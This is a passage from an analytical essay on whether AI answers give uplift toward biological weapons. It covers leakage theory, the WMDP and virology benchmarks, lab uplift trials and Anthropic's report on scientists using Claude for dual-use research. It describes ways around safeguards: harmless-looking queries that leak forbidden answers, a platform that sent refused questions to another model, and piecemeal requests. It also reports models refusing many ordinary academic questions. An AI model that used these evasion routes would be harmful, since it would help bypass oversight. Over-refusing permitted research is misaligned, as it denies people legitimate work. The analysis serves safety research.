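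A more general theorem covers every safeguard that keeps to the leakage limit. It assumes that an honest user also wants information, and it caps how much she can learn from a reply. The cap is the sum of the leakage limit, how uncertain she would still be about her own question if she knew the answer to the forbidden one, and how much the reply raises an attacker's confidence in permitted answers.

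The cap is tighter the more the two questions overlap. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same fact, knowing the forbidden answer would leave the researcher with no uncertainty, so the first of these amounts is zero. She can then learn hardly more than the attacker is allowed to, unless the reply points towards a permitted conclusion. If she wants to know about chocolate instead, knowing the forbidden answer wouldn't reduce her uncertainty at all. The cap is then higher than anything she could learn, so it doesn't limit her.

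Glukhov and colleagues conclude that proper defences "will inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". The theorem supports this where honest and malicious users need the same knowledge. It doesn't show how common that is, or how much a particular safeguard would reduce usefulness. It sets only an upper limit on usefulness, and a clumsy safeguard could fall far below that limit.

There is some evidence that current models make a worse trade-off between usefulness and leakage than they have to. *SNEAK* (2026) tests models on a harmless communication game in which a message should be useful without giving away too much about a secret. Vague messages leaked less but were less useful. Most models sent useful messages but leaked a lot, and none was consistently useful while leaking little. Some came close to the best trade-off anyone achieved in the game, so the others could have done better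 without reaching any theoretical limit.

### What did the asker already know?

Calculating leakage requires a value for p_before. When the cook ends at 0.85, the leakage is 0.30 if she started at 0.6, 1.04 if she started at 0.25, and 2.41 if she started at 0.05. The transcript is the same in all three cases, so a developer who reads it can't tell which figure applies.

Glukhov and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their experiment by using a second language model as the asker, because a researcher can read the probability it gives to each option. Researchers who study leaked secrets have a similar advantage. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* assumes that an attacker trying to guess a yes-or-no fact from a model's ordinary outputs knows what kinds of hidden text the model might have been given. Developers don't have comparable knowledge of their users. They could ask volunteers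 to answer the forbidden question before and after a conversation, but volunteers may know different things from the people the developers worry about.

The theoretical guarantees handle uncertainty about the asker by assuming the worst case from a chosen set of possible askers. The guarantee doesn't cover anyone left out of the set, such as an expert who needs one more fact. But if the set includes everyone imaginable, nearly every answer will be revealing to somebody, so the model can say very little.

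### Multiple-choice questions and practical skill

For their experiment, Glukhov and colleagues needed forbidden questions with known answers, which they took from WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*) had academics and consultants write the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The first version had 4,157 questions, each with four options, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

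A public test of dangerous knowledge would itself be a hazard. The WMDP questions therefore cover knowledge close to it, such as earlier stages of the same research, neighbouring topics, or single components. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against American export rules. In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues found that a model that asked a filtered model ordinary-looking questions gained, on average, more confidence in the correct WMDP answers than it did by using a standard jailbreak.

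WMDP tests knowledge. Its designers say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help much, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a sequence of steps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, likewise warns that differences in chemistry scores don't directly establish differences in capability for misuse. A person who learns the answers isn't necessarily able to use them either, as the Soviet plant's trouble with full written instructions suggests.

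Li and colleagues checked whether their public questions were a good proxy for more dangerous ones. They kept 122 sensitive biology questions private, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public set, both before and after the researchers removed relevant knowledge from the models. This suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the private ones. But the private questions were also multiple choice, so the check did not measure practical skill.

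Some of the questions don't test knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the answer options from the biology set without the questions. All three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, nearly a third. If they had been guessing independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. The options evidently often give away the answer, perhaps through their wording. An asker who starts at 0.8 because of such a giveaway and finishes at 0.95 shows a leakage of only 0.16. If the same asker had started at 0.25, the leakage would be 1.27. A test with many such questions may therefore understate how much a model's answers could teach.

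The four options also give the asker help that real life doesn't. A cook with a failed batch has no list of four causes guaranteed to include the right one. She may not even know which question to ask, just as the physicists who tried to copy the TEA laser often didn't. A fragment that gave her the right question would be valuable, but the measure can't capture that value because the test already supplies the question.

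The set may also have become too easy. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone can download, scores 86% on the biology questions and 76.5% on the chemistry ones, where guessing would give 25%. If such a model can already answer most of the questions, getting the answers from a guarded chatbot gives little uplift.

### Who decides what is forbidden?

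The theory takes a list of forbidden questions as given. WMDP is an awkward choice because hardly anyone treats its questions as forbidden. In the peer-reviewed version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that experts had not considered the questions explicitly dangerous. They kept 744 questions that at least one of two filtering models flagged as unsafe. This made the test of the filters fairer, but it means that the models' flags determined what counted as impermissible.

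Experts also disagree, as the American biosecurity board did when it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper. The theory can't settle such disagreements, but it does show the risk of forbidding too much. The trade-off theorem applies the tightest cap that any forbidden question produces, so adding a question to the list can lower the cap for honest users but never raise it. A developer who adds doubtful cases to be safe will eventually restrict students who ask about ordinary biology.

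### Uplift and detection together

Leakage measures what an asker learned from a model, but not whether he could have learned it elsewhere or whether the developer could have caught him. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test that covers both in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They imagine an attacker who runs a weak, unsafeguarded model on his own computer and can also query a strong model that refuses harmful requests. His uplift is the share of harmful tasks he completes with the strong model's help, minus the share the weak model completes alone.

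This works only with tasks that the weak model can't do and that the strong model can do but refuses when asked directly. Existing tests rarely met all three conditions. Two Claude models from 2024 and 2025 answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker would not have needed to hide anything. Brown and colleagues had a model rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more harmful, then filtered the results. Of 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 biology questions and some on computer security. Because of the danger, they share the questions with other researchers only under controlled access.

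The new questions also seem to track ability in biology much better than the WMDP biology questions do. Across ten models, scores on the new questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a general measure of biology ability, compared with 0.11 for the WMDP questions.

Detectability is how well a monitor can tell harmful use from ordinary use. The test scores monitors on single messages and on a user's history across conversations. Detectability and uplift need to be measured together because neither is enough alone. Suppose 100 people try a kind of misuse in which the model raises their chance of success by 40 percentage points, but monitors stop 95 of them. The model then adds about two successes. If 100 people try another kind, in which the model raises the chance by only 15 points but monitors stop only 10 of them, it adds 13 or 14. A developer who looked only at uplift would focus on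 the first kind, even though the second leads to more added successes. In the 2025 experiment, a strong model's answers to innocent-looking questions helped a weak model considerably, and monitors that read one message at a time were worse at spotting this than at spotting jailbreaks.

With 50 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct when several strong models agreed on it, rather than checking every answer in a laboratory, and those models could share a mistake. The uplift also depends on which weak model they chose for comparison, so it will shrink as freely available models improve, even if the strong model's answers contain just as much information.

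The weak model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. It can read every answer instantly, without the impatience a person might feel, but it can't do physical work, and its task ends when it picks an option.

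## Do AI answers make people more capable in the laboratory?

The simplest way to find out is to put beginners in a laboratory, give a random half of them a chatbot, and compare how many in each group finish the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with 153 people in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented a virology laboratory workflow, and could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

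The trial tested practical laboratory skill. The 153 participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials to choose from, but no instructions and nobody to ask. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

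### One trial, two findings

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But Hong and colleagues also estimate that chatbots made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. Both results can be right because they measure different things, and neither is very precise.

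The first finding depends on nine people. One more finisher in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from chatbots cutting the chance of finishing by three quarters to chatbots more than doubling it.

The second finding uses much more of the data, because it counts people who managed some tasks but not all. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pooled all five. It gave a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and about an 85% probability that chatbots help at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the ratio was 1.32.

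If the three core tasks were independent, a 1.42-fold gain on each would multiply the chance of finishing all three by nearly 2.9. The model's estimate is much lower, probably in part because it accounts for differences in participants' skill. As with the six-step chain, someone good at one task was likely to manage the next one anyway.

Chatbots also seem to have helped people get further in the tasks without helping them finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step except one. The exception was the last step of a task that required analysing DNA sequences. The models often got those sequences wrong and also recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This resembles the chain with one stuck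 step, where help with the other steps barely changes the final result. The trial stopped at week eight, and people who had got further by then might still have finished with more time.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The upper end of the pooled interval is more useful because it suggests that an average gain of more than 2.6 times per task is unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

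The clearest gain was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), though with this many comparisons one could easily look significant by chance.

The 55.3% may be the more surprising number. The researchers had expected beginners to struggle with cell culture, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half managed it with a search engine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits the idea that some skills have to be shown.

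People who used the chatbots more were not detectably more likely to succeed at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to think chatbots had helped them less, while the people without chatbots grew more convinced that chatbots would have helped them.

None of this shows whether a beginner could set up a laboratory. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. Participants also used models from mid-2025, so the trial doesn't establish an upper limit on what later models could do.

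### Ten people at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller trial of hands-on laboratory skills, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, while the other five could use only the internet.

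On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A final laboratory check confirmed the intended product for three people in the o1 group and two in the other.

Even the first-attempt result could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded in either group, a random split would still put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. An expert briefly helped anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say only that its results are consistent with uplift.

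The researchers' observations of people at work are more informative. In early practice runs, they used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but people then complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. A short hint specific to the machine in front of them would apparently have helped more than either model's answers.

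### Questions on a screen

Chatbots help beginners much more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used eight sets of hard biology problems that tested knowledge and planning. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between chatbots and the internet alone. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer task each, either with chatbots or with the internet alone. The chatbots included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all from the first half of 2025.

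Accuracy rose from about 5% without chatbots to over 17% with them, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe people with chatbots as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The gain is large, although six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people.

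Beginners with chatbots did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, the researchers had given both groups the key published paper, and the people without chatbots scored slightly higher (58% against 53%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that a chatbot would have helped people find the paper, so providing it removed that advantage. If so, the uplift in this case depended on what other resources people had. But a mistake also left participants without part of the instructions for that set, so I wouldn't rely on this result.

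The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% by itself, while beginners with chatbots scored 25%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a beginner will do with it.

Zhang and colleagues also had language models rate how participants had worked, based on their answers. By this measure, access to chatbots led to a 37-percentage-point increase in the share of answers in which someone corrected a major error, though the interval is wide (6 to 67 points). Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help. If the ratings are right, people may underestimate how much they gain from being told what went wrong.

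Of the participants with chatbots, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants who didn't mention a difficulty may still have had one, and some of the question sets contain ordinary academic questions that no safeguard should block. Models also differ a lot in how often they refuse. When SecureBio ran two of the same sets on Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, they refused between 35% and 90% of the questions.

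### The test closest to debugging cues

One of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), covers troubleshooting in virology laboratory work, so it tests the quality of debugging cues more directly than any trial does. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. Guessing true or false at random for four statements would get them all right one time in 16.

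| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Beginners with the internet | 5.1% |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% |
| Beginners with mid-2025 chatbots | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone (July 2026) | About 54% |

The first three scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the last from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except chatbots and colleagues. In a separate report, SecureBio describes another unreleased model that beat every model it had previously tested.

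With a score of 54%, the model got nearly half the questions wrong. But the marking is strict, and an answer with one mistake may still contain several good hints. A source that is right about half the time can also save users a lot of searching if they can recognise a failed repair and try again, as in the example of the cook with eight possible faults.

Like WMDP, this test supplies questions in which an expert has already described the problem in the right technical terms. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners' difficulty asking the right questions may partly explain the gap between benchmark and laboratory results.

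High scores on this test should therefore make us worry more about people who already have some training, since they can describe what went wrong. Neither laboratory trial included such people.

### Making a plan and improving one

Trials have also tested planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon of a model not yet released. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) People with little or no relevant education wrote plans for imagined attacks, and specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

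The specialists sometimes rated the model's instructions as highly as an expert's. But the researchers confirmed a material gain over ordinary search tools only in the radiological domain. Both results can hold because a model's instructions can be very good without adding much to what a search engine offers.

The design is especially relevant to leakage because it separates creating a plan from revising one. One group planned with the model from the start, a second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a draft is in the third group's position.

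The revision comparison lacks a control group. The people who never had the model left after the first day, so nobody revised a plan using only a search engine. Most people would improve a plan given another day, so any gain in the third group combines the model's help with the benefit of a second try.

Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by the research organisation RAND, which used language models from the summer of 2023. All 15 teams had internet access, and RAND randomly assigned some of them a model as well. It found no significant difference in viability between the biological plans of teams with a model and those without. The trial was small and the models are old, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

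### What the developers decided

Developers can't wait for a perfect trial before each release. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it is treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biological and chemical risk, a level in its own safety framework, and has added safeguards to match. A company can take such precautions without having measured a model's effect on people.

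Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one, called CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Well-resourced actors are likely to have the equipment and training that make a fragment useful. The trials described above tested only people with little or no expertise, so they can't confirm or contradict this judgment.

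The International AI Safety Report 2026 says several developers adopted stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. That is a much weaker claim than finding that a model gives such help. The evidence could support little more, because the largest laboratory trial would have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three.

### From a test result to a risk

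Righetti, also a senior author of the large laboratory trial, sets out the assumptions needed to turn results like these into an estimate of yearly risk. To meet his starting threshold, a randomised trial would have to show that AI enables an extra 10 percentage points of science graduates to complete a full virology procedure in a laboratory within three months.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group finished 1.4 points behind. A rough 95% interval from the trial's counts runs from 10 points behind to 7 points ahead, so the mid-2025 models probably fell short of the threshold. The comparison is only approximate, because participants had just eight weeks and many had not graduated, but their tasks were separate and partly simplified.

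Suppose that a later model does cross the threshold. Righetti then needs six quantities:

- how many people have the education and money to try
- what share of them could do the laboratory work
- what share of those would also get past the practical obstacles and the police
- how many would want to attack anyone
- how likely a release would be to start an epidemic
- how many people an epidemic would kill

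He rates the evidence as good for the first and last, moderate for the third and poor for the other three. A laboratory trial can improve the second estimate, and a planning trial may help with the third. No trial of this kind helps estimate the fourth or fifth. A multiple-choice test score is even less direct evidence, because using it requires an assumption about how scores translate into success in the laboratory.

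Righetti's estimate depends heavily on an assumption about motive, which no test of a chatbot's biology knowledge could check. His AI scenario doubles the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million, and also doubles the share among people without such degrees. Without those increases, his central values would give a final risk about 40% lower.

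His reviewers' estimates were close to his own, which is mildly reassuring. But they had seen his analysis, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

### The trial that nobody has run

None of these studies separates the effect of fragments from that of fuller help. Participants in the large laboratory trial could ask for complete step-by-step instructions, and got them for some tasks. The people at Los Alamos had more detail than they wanted. Even in the Amazon study, the model could rewrite a whole plan instead of correcting one part. A gain in any of these trials might have come from explicit recipes, and the lack of a clear gain doesn't show that fragments are harmless.

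A trial of fragments could use something as safe as tempering chocolate. Everyone would receive the same flawed method and spend a day trying it. On the second day they would all try again, in four randomly chosen groups:

| Group | Help on the second day |
|---|---|
| Search only | The internet, with no chatbot |
| Fragments | A chatbot that gives orders, ranges and debugging cues, but never a full recipe |
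| Full help | A chatbot that answers anything |
| Mismatched fragments | The same number of hints, written for another participant's failed batch |

Comparing the second group with the first would show what fragments add to a search engine. Comparing it with the third would show how much a complete recipe adds to the fragments, and comparing it with the fourth would show how much of the fragments' value comes from addressing the person's own failure. Because the search-only group also gets a second day, readers would not mistake improvement from practice for help from the chatbot. Extra groups that received only one kind of fragment would test whether each kind helps more when combined with the others, as the arithmetic of chains predicts.

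Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would show where the hints help and avoid leaving only nine finishers to compare. They also argue that uplift studies should focus on how people use the AI instead of on statistical significance. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but a trial comparing four kinds of help also needs a large sample. If 20% of the search-only group succeeded and fragments raised this to 35%, the researchers would need about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total would be 540 people, three and a half times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

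Chocolate has the advantage of being cheap. The trial should include both trained pastry cooks and beginners, since fragments ought to help them differently. It would then have to be repeated with a harmless laboratory procedure before anyone applied the results to biology.

In the meantime, experts could label each answer in the chat logs that Hong and colleagues collected as a fragment or a full procedure, then check which kind more often came before a successful step. This comparison would tend to make fragments look less useful than they are, because people ask for fragments such as debugging help when they are already in trouble.

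## What has been seen in real use?

Trials show what people can do with a chatbot on tasks set by researchers, but not what people ask for when they work on their own projects. AI companies can see some of this in their users' conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.

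Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

| Research | Help sought | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | A grant application | A classifier blocked the application, but Claude later helped edit written results |
| Bird flu | Study planning, data analysis, editing | Helped for weeks, using only Anthropic's weakest models |
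| The virus family that includes smallpox | A grant application | Drafted all of it in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | A database and design software, with medicines as the stated goal | Helped, largely unimpeded |
| Toxins | Redesign by computer, and progress reports | Helped, largely unimpeded |

### How the company found them

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have strengthened some of a virus's properties. Doing so can help vaccine developers but can also make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to investigate the blocked request.

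The request was traced to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many were virologists, with links to both civilian and military institutions. The platform's developer had arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the network behind them, and informed governments and the other AI companies affected, but the operator was back within days.

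Anthropic says less about how it noticed the other four. The account in the smallpox-family case was linked to a network the company had already banned. Anthropic banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its location rules, which didn't require judging their research. It might never have noticed a scientist doing the same research under her own name in a permitted country.

Several news articles have "blocked" in the headline, including WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, which carries an Associated Press report. The word is accurate for the first grant application, but in the other four cases Claude helped with the research before any ban.

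### What the scientists gained

The bird flu case comes closest to the leakage that Aluna Labs described. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and some of the help was directional hints about how to interpret results and which experiments to prioritize. The researcher could act on these hints because they already had a research plan and, Anthropic thinks, probably had access to virus samples.

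Anthropic nevertheless estimates that the researcher gained little and that most of the help was clerical. Its classifiers block this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which can't do expert-level biology. The estimate is plausible, but it is based on the company's own reading of the conversations and of its models' abilities. Nobody compared the researcher's progress with what it would have been without Claude.

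Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the whole grant application on the smallpox family, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and what to do if something went wrong. The result was a complete plan rather than a fragment, though a funding proposal is much less detailed than laboratory instructions.

In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson surveys the reactions and quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who said he had seen no case among the five that "couldn't have been achieved without AI". Eloit is very likely right, since these were professionals who could have written their own applications. But saving time can also be a form of uplift, and a scientist who drafts an application in an hour has more time for the laboratory. Eloit added that AI puts such methods within reach of more people. That claim has to be tested in the trials, because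 none of the five users was a novice.

### Why nobody could tell what the research was for

"What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," said Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence. The company shut the work down anyway because missing a real threat could have severe consequences, Volz reports in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

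A vaccine developer and someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous might both ask a chatbot to summarise the same papers, analyse the same kind of data and draft much the same proposal. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. The trade-off theorem is most restrictive when legitimate and harmful uses need the same information, as they do here.

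Anthropic built its classifier to keep novices away from information about known weapons, so by design it let through the work on new compounds in the venom and toxin cases. The company concludes that a classifier alone can't both allow the benefits of such research and prevent the harm, and it has put tighter rules on its newer models.

Asking users about their purpose would not necessarily help, even if they answered honestly. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. One of them could have described her work honestly to a chatbot and been wrong about its purpose.

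Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could determine from the five cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding and other evidence that the country has such a programme. A chatbot conversation contains little of this information unless the user mentions it.

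Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, thinks this is too generous. He points out that the users in all five cases tried to hide who they were and get around the company's controls, which he doesn't think conscientious researchers do. However, anyone in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, even for harmless purposes. Suppose that one in 100 of the scientists who use Claude from such countries works on weapons. Since all of them have to hide their location, learning that a particular scientist has done so leaves the chance that they work on weapons at one in 100.

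Other signs are more informative. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins and viral proteins in official progress reports deliberately vague. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of weapons scientists would do this, but only one in 20 honest scientists would, since they might be protecting unpublished results. The chance that this scientist works on weapons would then rise from 1% to about 9%. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but the odds would still be about ten to one that the scientist was honest. Nobody knows the real numbers, which is a large part of the company's problem.

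### Requests that look ordinary one at a time

According to Anthropic, sophisticated users can get help through exchanges that look beneficial but show clear warning signs when read in context. The biology cases are mixed evidence for this, because two of them involved a request for a whole grant application. Other parts of the same document contain better examples.

In one case, a purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to request price quotes, write tender documents and look up suppliers. Together, these tasks helped him get around European trade controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

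Another case is almost a textbook mosaic. A user in China, who described himself as a defence intelligence writer, spent dozens of sessions with Claude on a foreign weapon that had recently become public. He tried to narrow down who supplied one of its components. His sources were open databases and published reports, but Claude helped him find the relevant facts and weigh them against each other. Even under the strict chapter on classifying compilations, this kind of expert selection counts as new information.

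In the third case, which did not involve weapons, a company used Claude to play thousands of invented people on its dating apps and told customers that everyone they met there was human. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing service, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange.

These cases support the claim that a harmful project can go unnoticed when its parts are seen separately. They are weaker evidence that technical hints add up to a dangerous capability, because they involved purchasing, open-source research and fraud. None depended on knowing the order of steps in a procedure or why an experiment failed.

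### What do 35 research efforts amount to?

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all of them as potentially concerning. Anthropic itself calls most of them ordinary civilian science and says that some had notable dual-use potential. If most were ordinary, at most about 17 were worrying, and probably fewer.

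The company doesn't say how many users or conversations it searched, so we can't calculate a rate from the count. Because the search covered only activity linked to particular state institutions, it could not have found novices working alone, and their absence from the results is no evidence that they don't exist.

McPhillips also quotes a line from the same document, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic wrote this about hacking, though in a story about bioweapons it sounds like a finding about biology. Some evidence about people who aren't scientists comes from a University of Cambridge study published in July 2026. The Irish Times reports that the study found Boko Haram militants had used several companies' chatbots for combat operations, weapons engineering and propaganda. The weapons were conventional, and the users' purpose was clear.

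Anthropic's evidence has other limits. The company chose the cases itself, and says they are among the most notable it has found and not typical of misuse. Two outside specialists reviewed the document before its release, but no independent audit of the underlying conversations seems to exist. The company also has an interest in how the public sees these events. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public in the autumn, and a report like this advertises both the power of its models and its own vigilance. But the company also admits, to its own disadvantage, that much of the work passed its classifier and that a banned operator returned within days.

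Nobody has shown that any of the five projects led to a weapon, or that anyone was trying to make one. Anthropic presents the projects as evidence that scientists linked to certain states want its models for dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. It says they aren't evidence of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude.

### How outsiders reacted

The two specialists who reviewed the document in advance were alarmed. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, told Volz that it provided real-world support for fears that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens. She warned that AI could let them "hide in plain sight, using seemingly legitimate research". Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored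 biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. His description goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic doesn't know whether any of these people were developing weapons. He may have been relying on his beliefs about the states involved, since he also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop such weapons.

Several academics were much calmer. Kristian Andersen, a biologist, told the journal *Science* that it was just basic research, according to Wain-Hobson. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, judged that models like Claude have so far had a fairly limited net effect on biological risk, according to *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Enikos' Greek account of a New York Times analysis. He thinks this could change as developers improve models built for biological research, which learn from genetic data instead of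 ordinary text.

Monarez and Endy disagree less than they appear to, because she was talking mainly about what people are trying to do with AI, while he was talking mainly about how much AI has changed the danger so far. Scientists linked to a military institute could be very interested in a chatbot even if it barely helps them.

Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a survey of more than 100 national security experts. In it, 70% believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. That figure combines views about the present and the near future, so it would include an expert who agreed with Endy about the present but expected rapid progress.

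*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks article by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a position between the two camps. It argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people make some changes to existing viruses that once only experts could make, but that the tools can't invent a virus from nothing and nobody can manufacture one without essential biological supplies. These tools include specialised design software, so this is only partly a judgement about chatbots.

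Other critics were more concerned about who had made the decisions. One academic quoted in the *Science* coverage feared for legitimate research if a company could decide for itself what was too dangerous and "just shut it down". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies were making value judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, feared that a company would one day choose not to stop dangerous work. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* quotes his complaint that the country is relying on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also stresses that no law had required Anthropic to step in. Anthropic's five decisions give both the academic and Casar grounds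 for concern, since the company banned scientists whose purpose it didn't know, under rules it had written itself.

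## What should an answer to an ambiguous question leave out?

Banning a user stops only their later questions. A developer also needs a policy for answering the current question, usually without knowing who asked it. One policy is to guess what the asker intends, then either answer in full or refuse. Another is to give everyone an answer that leaves out whatever would be dangerous if the asker meant harm. A third is to refuse all questions on a subject, such as virology, including many harmless ones. Developers mostly combine these policies, but they differ in which one they rely on most.

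### The same question in two versions

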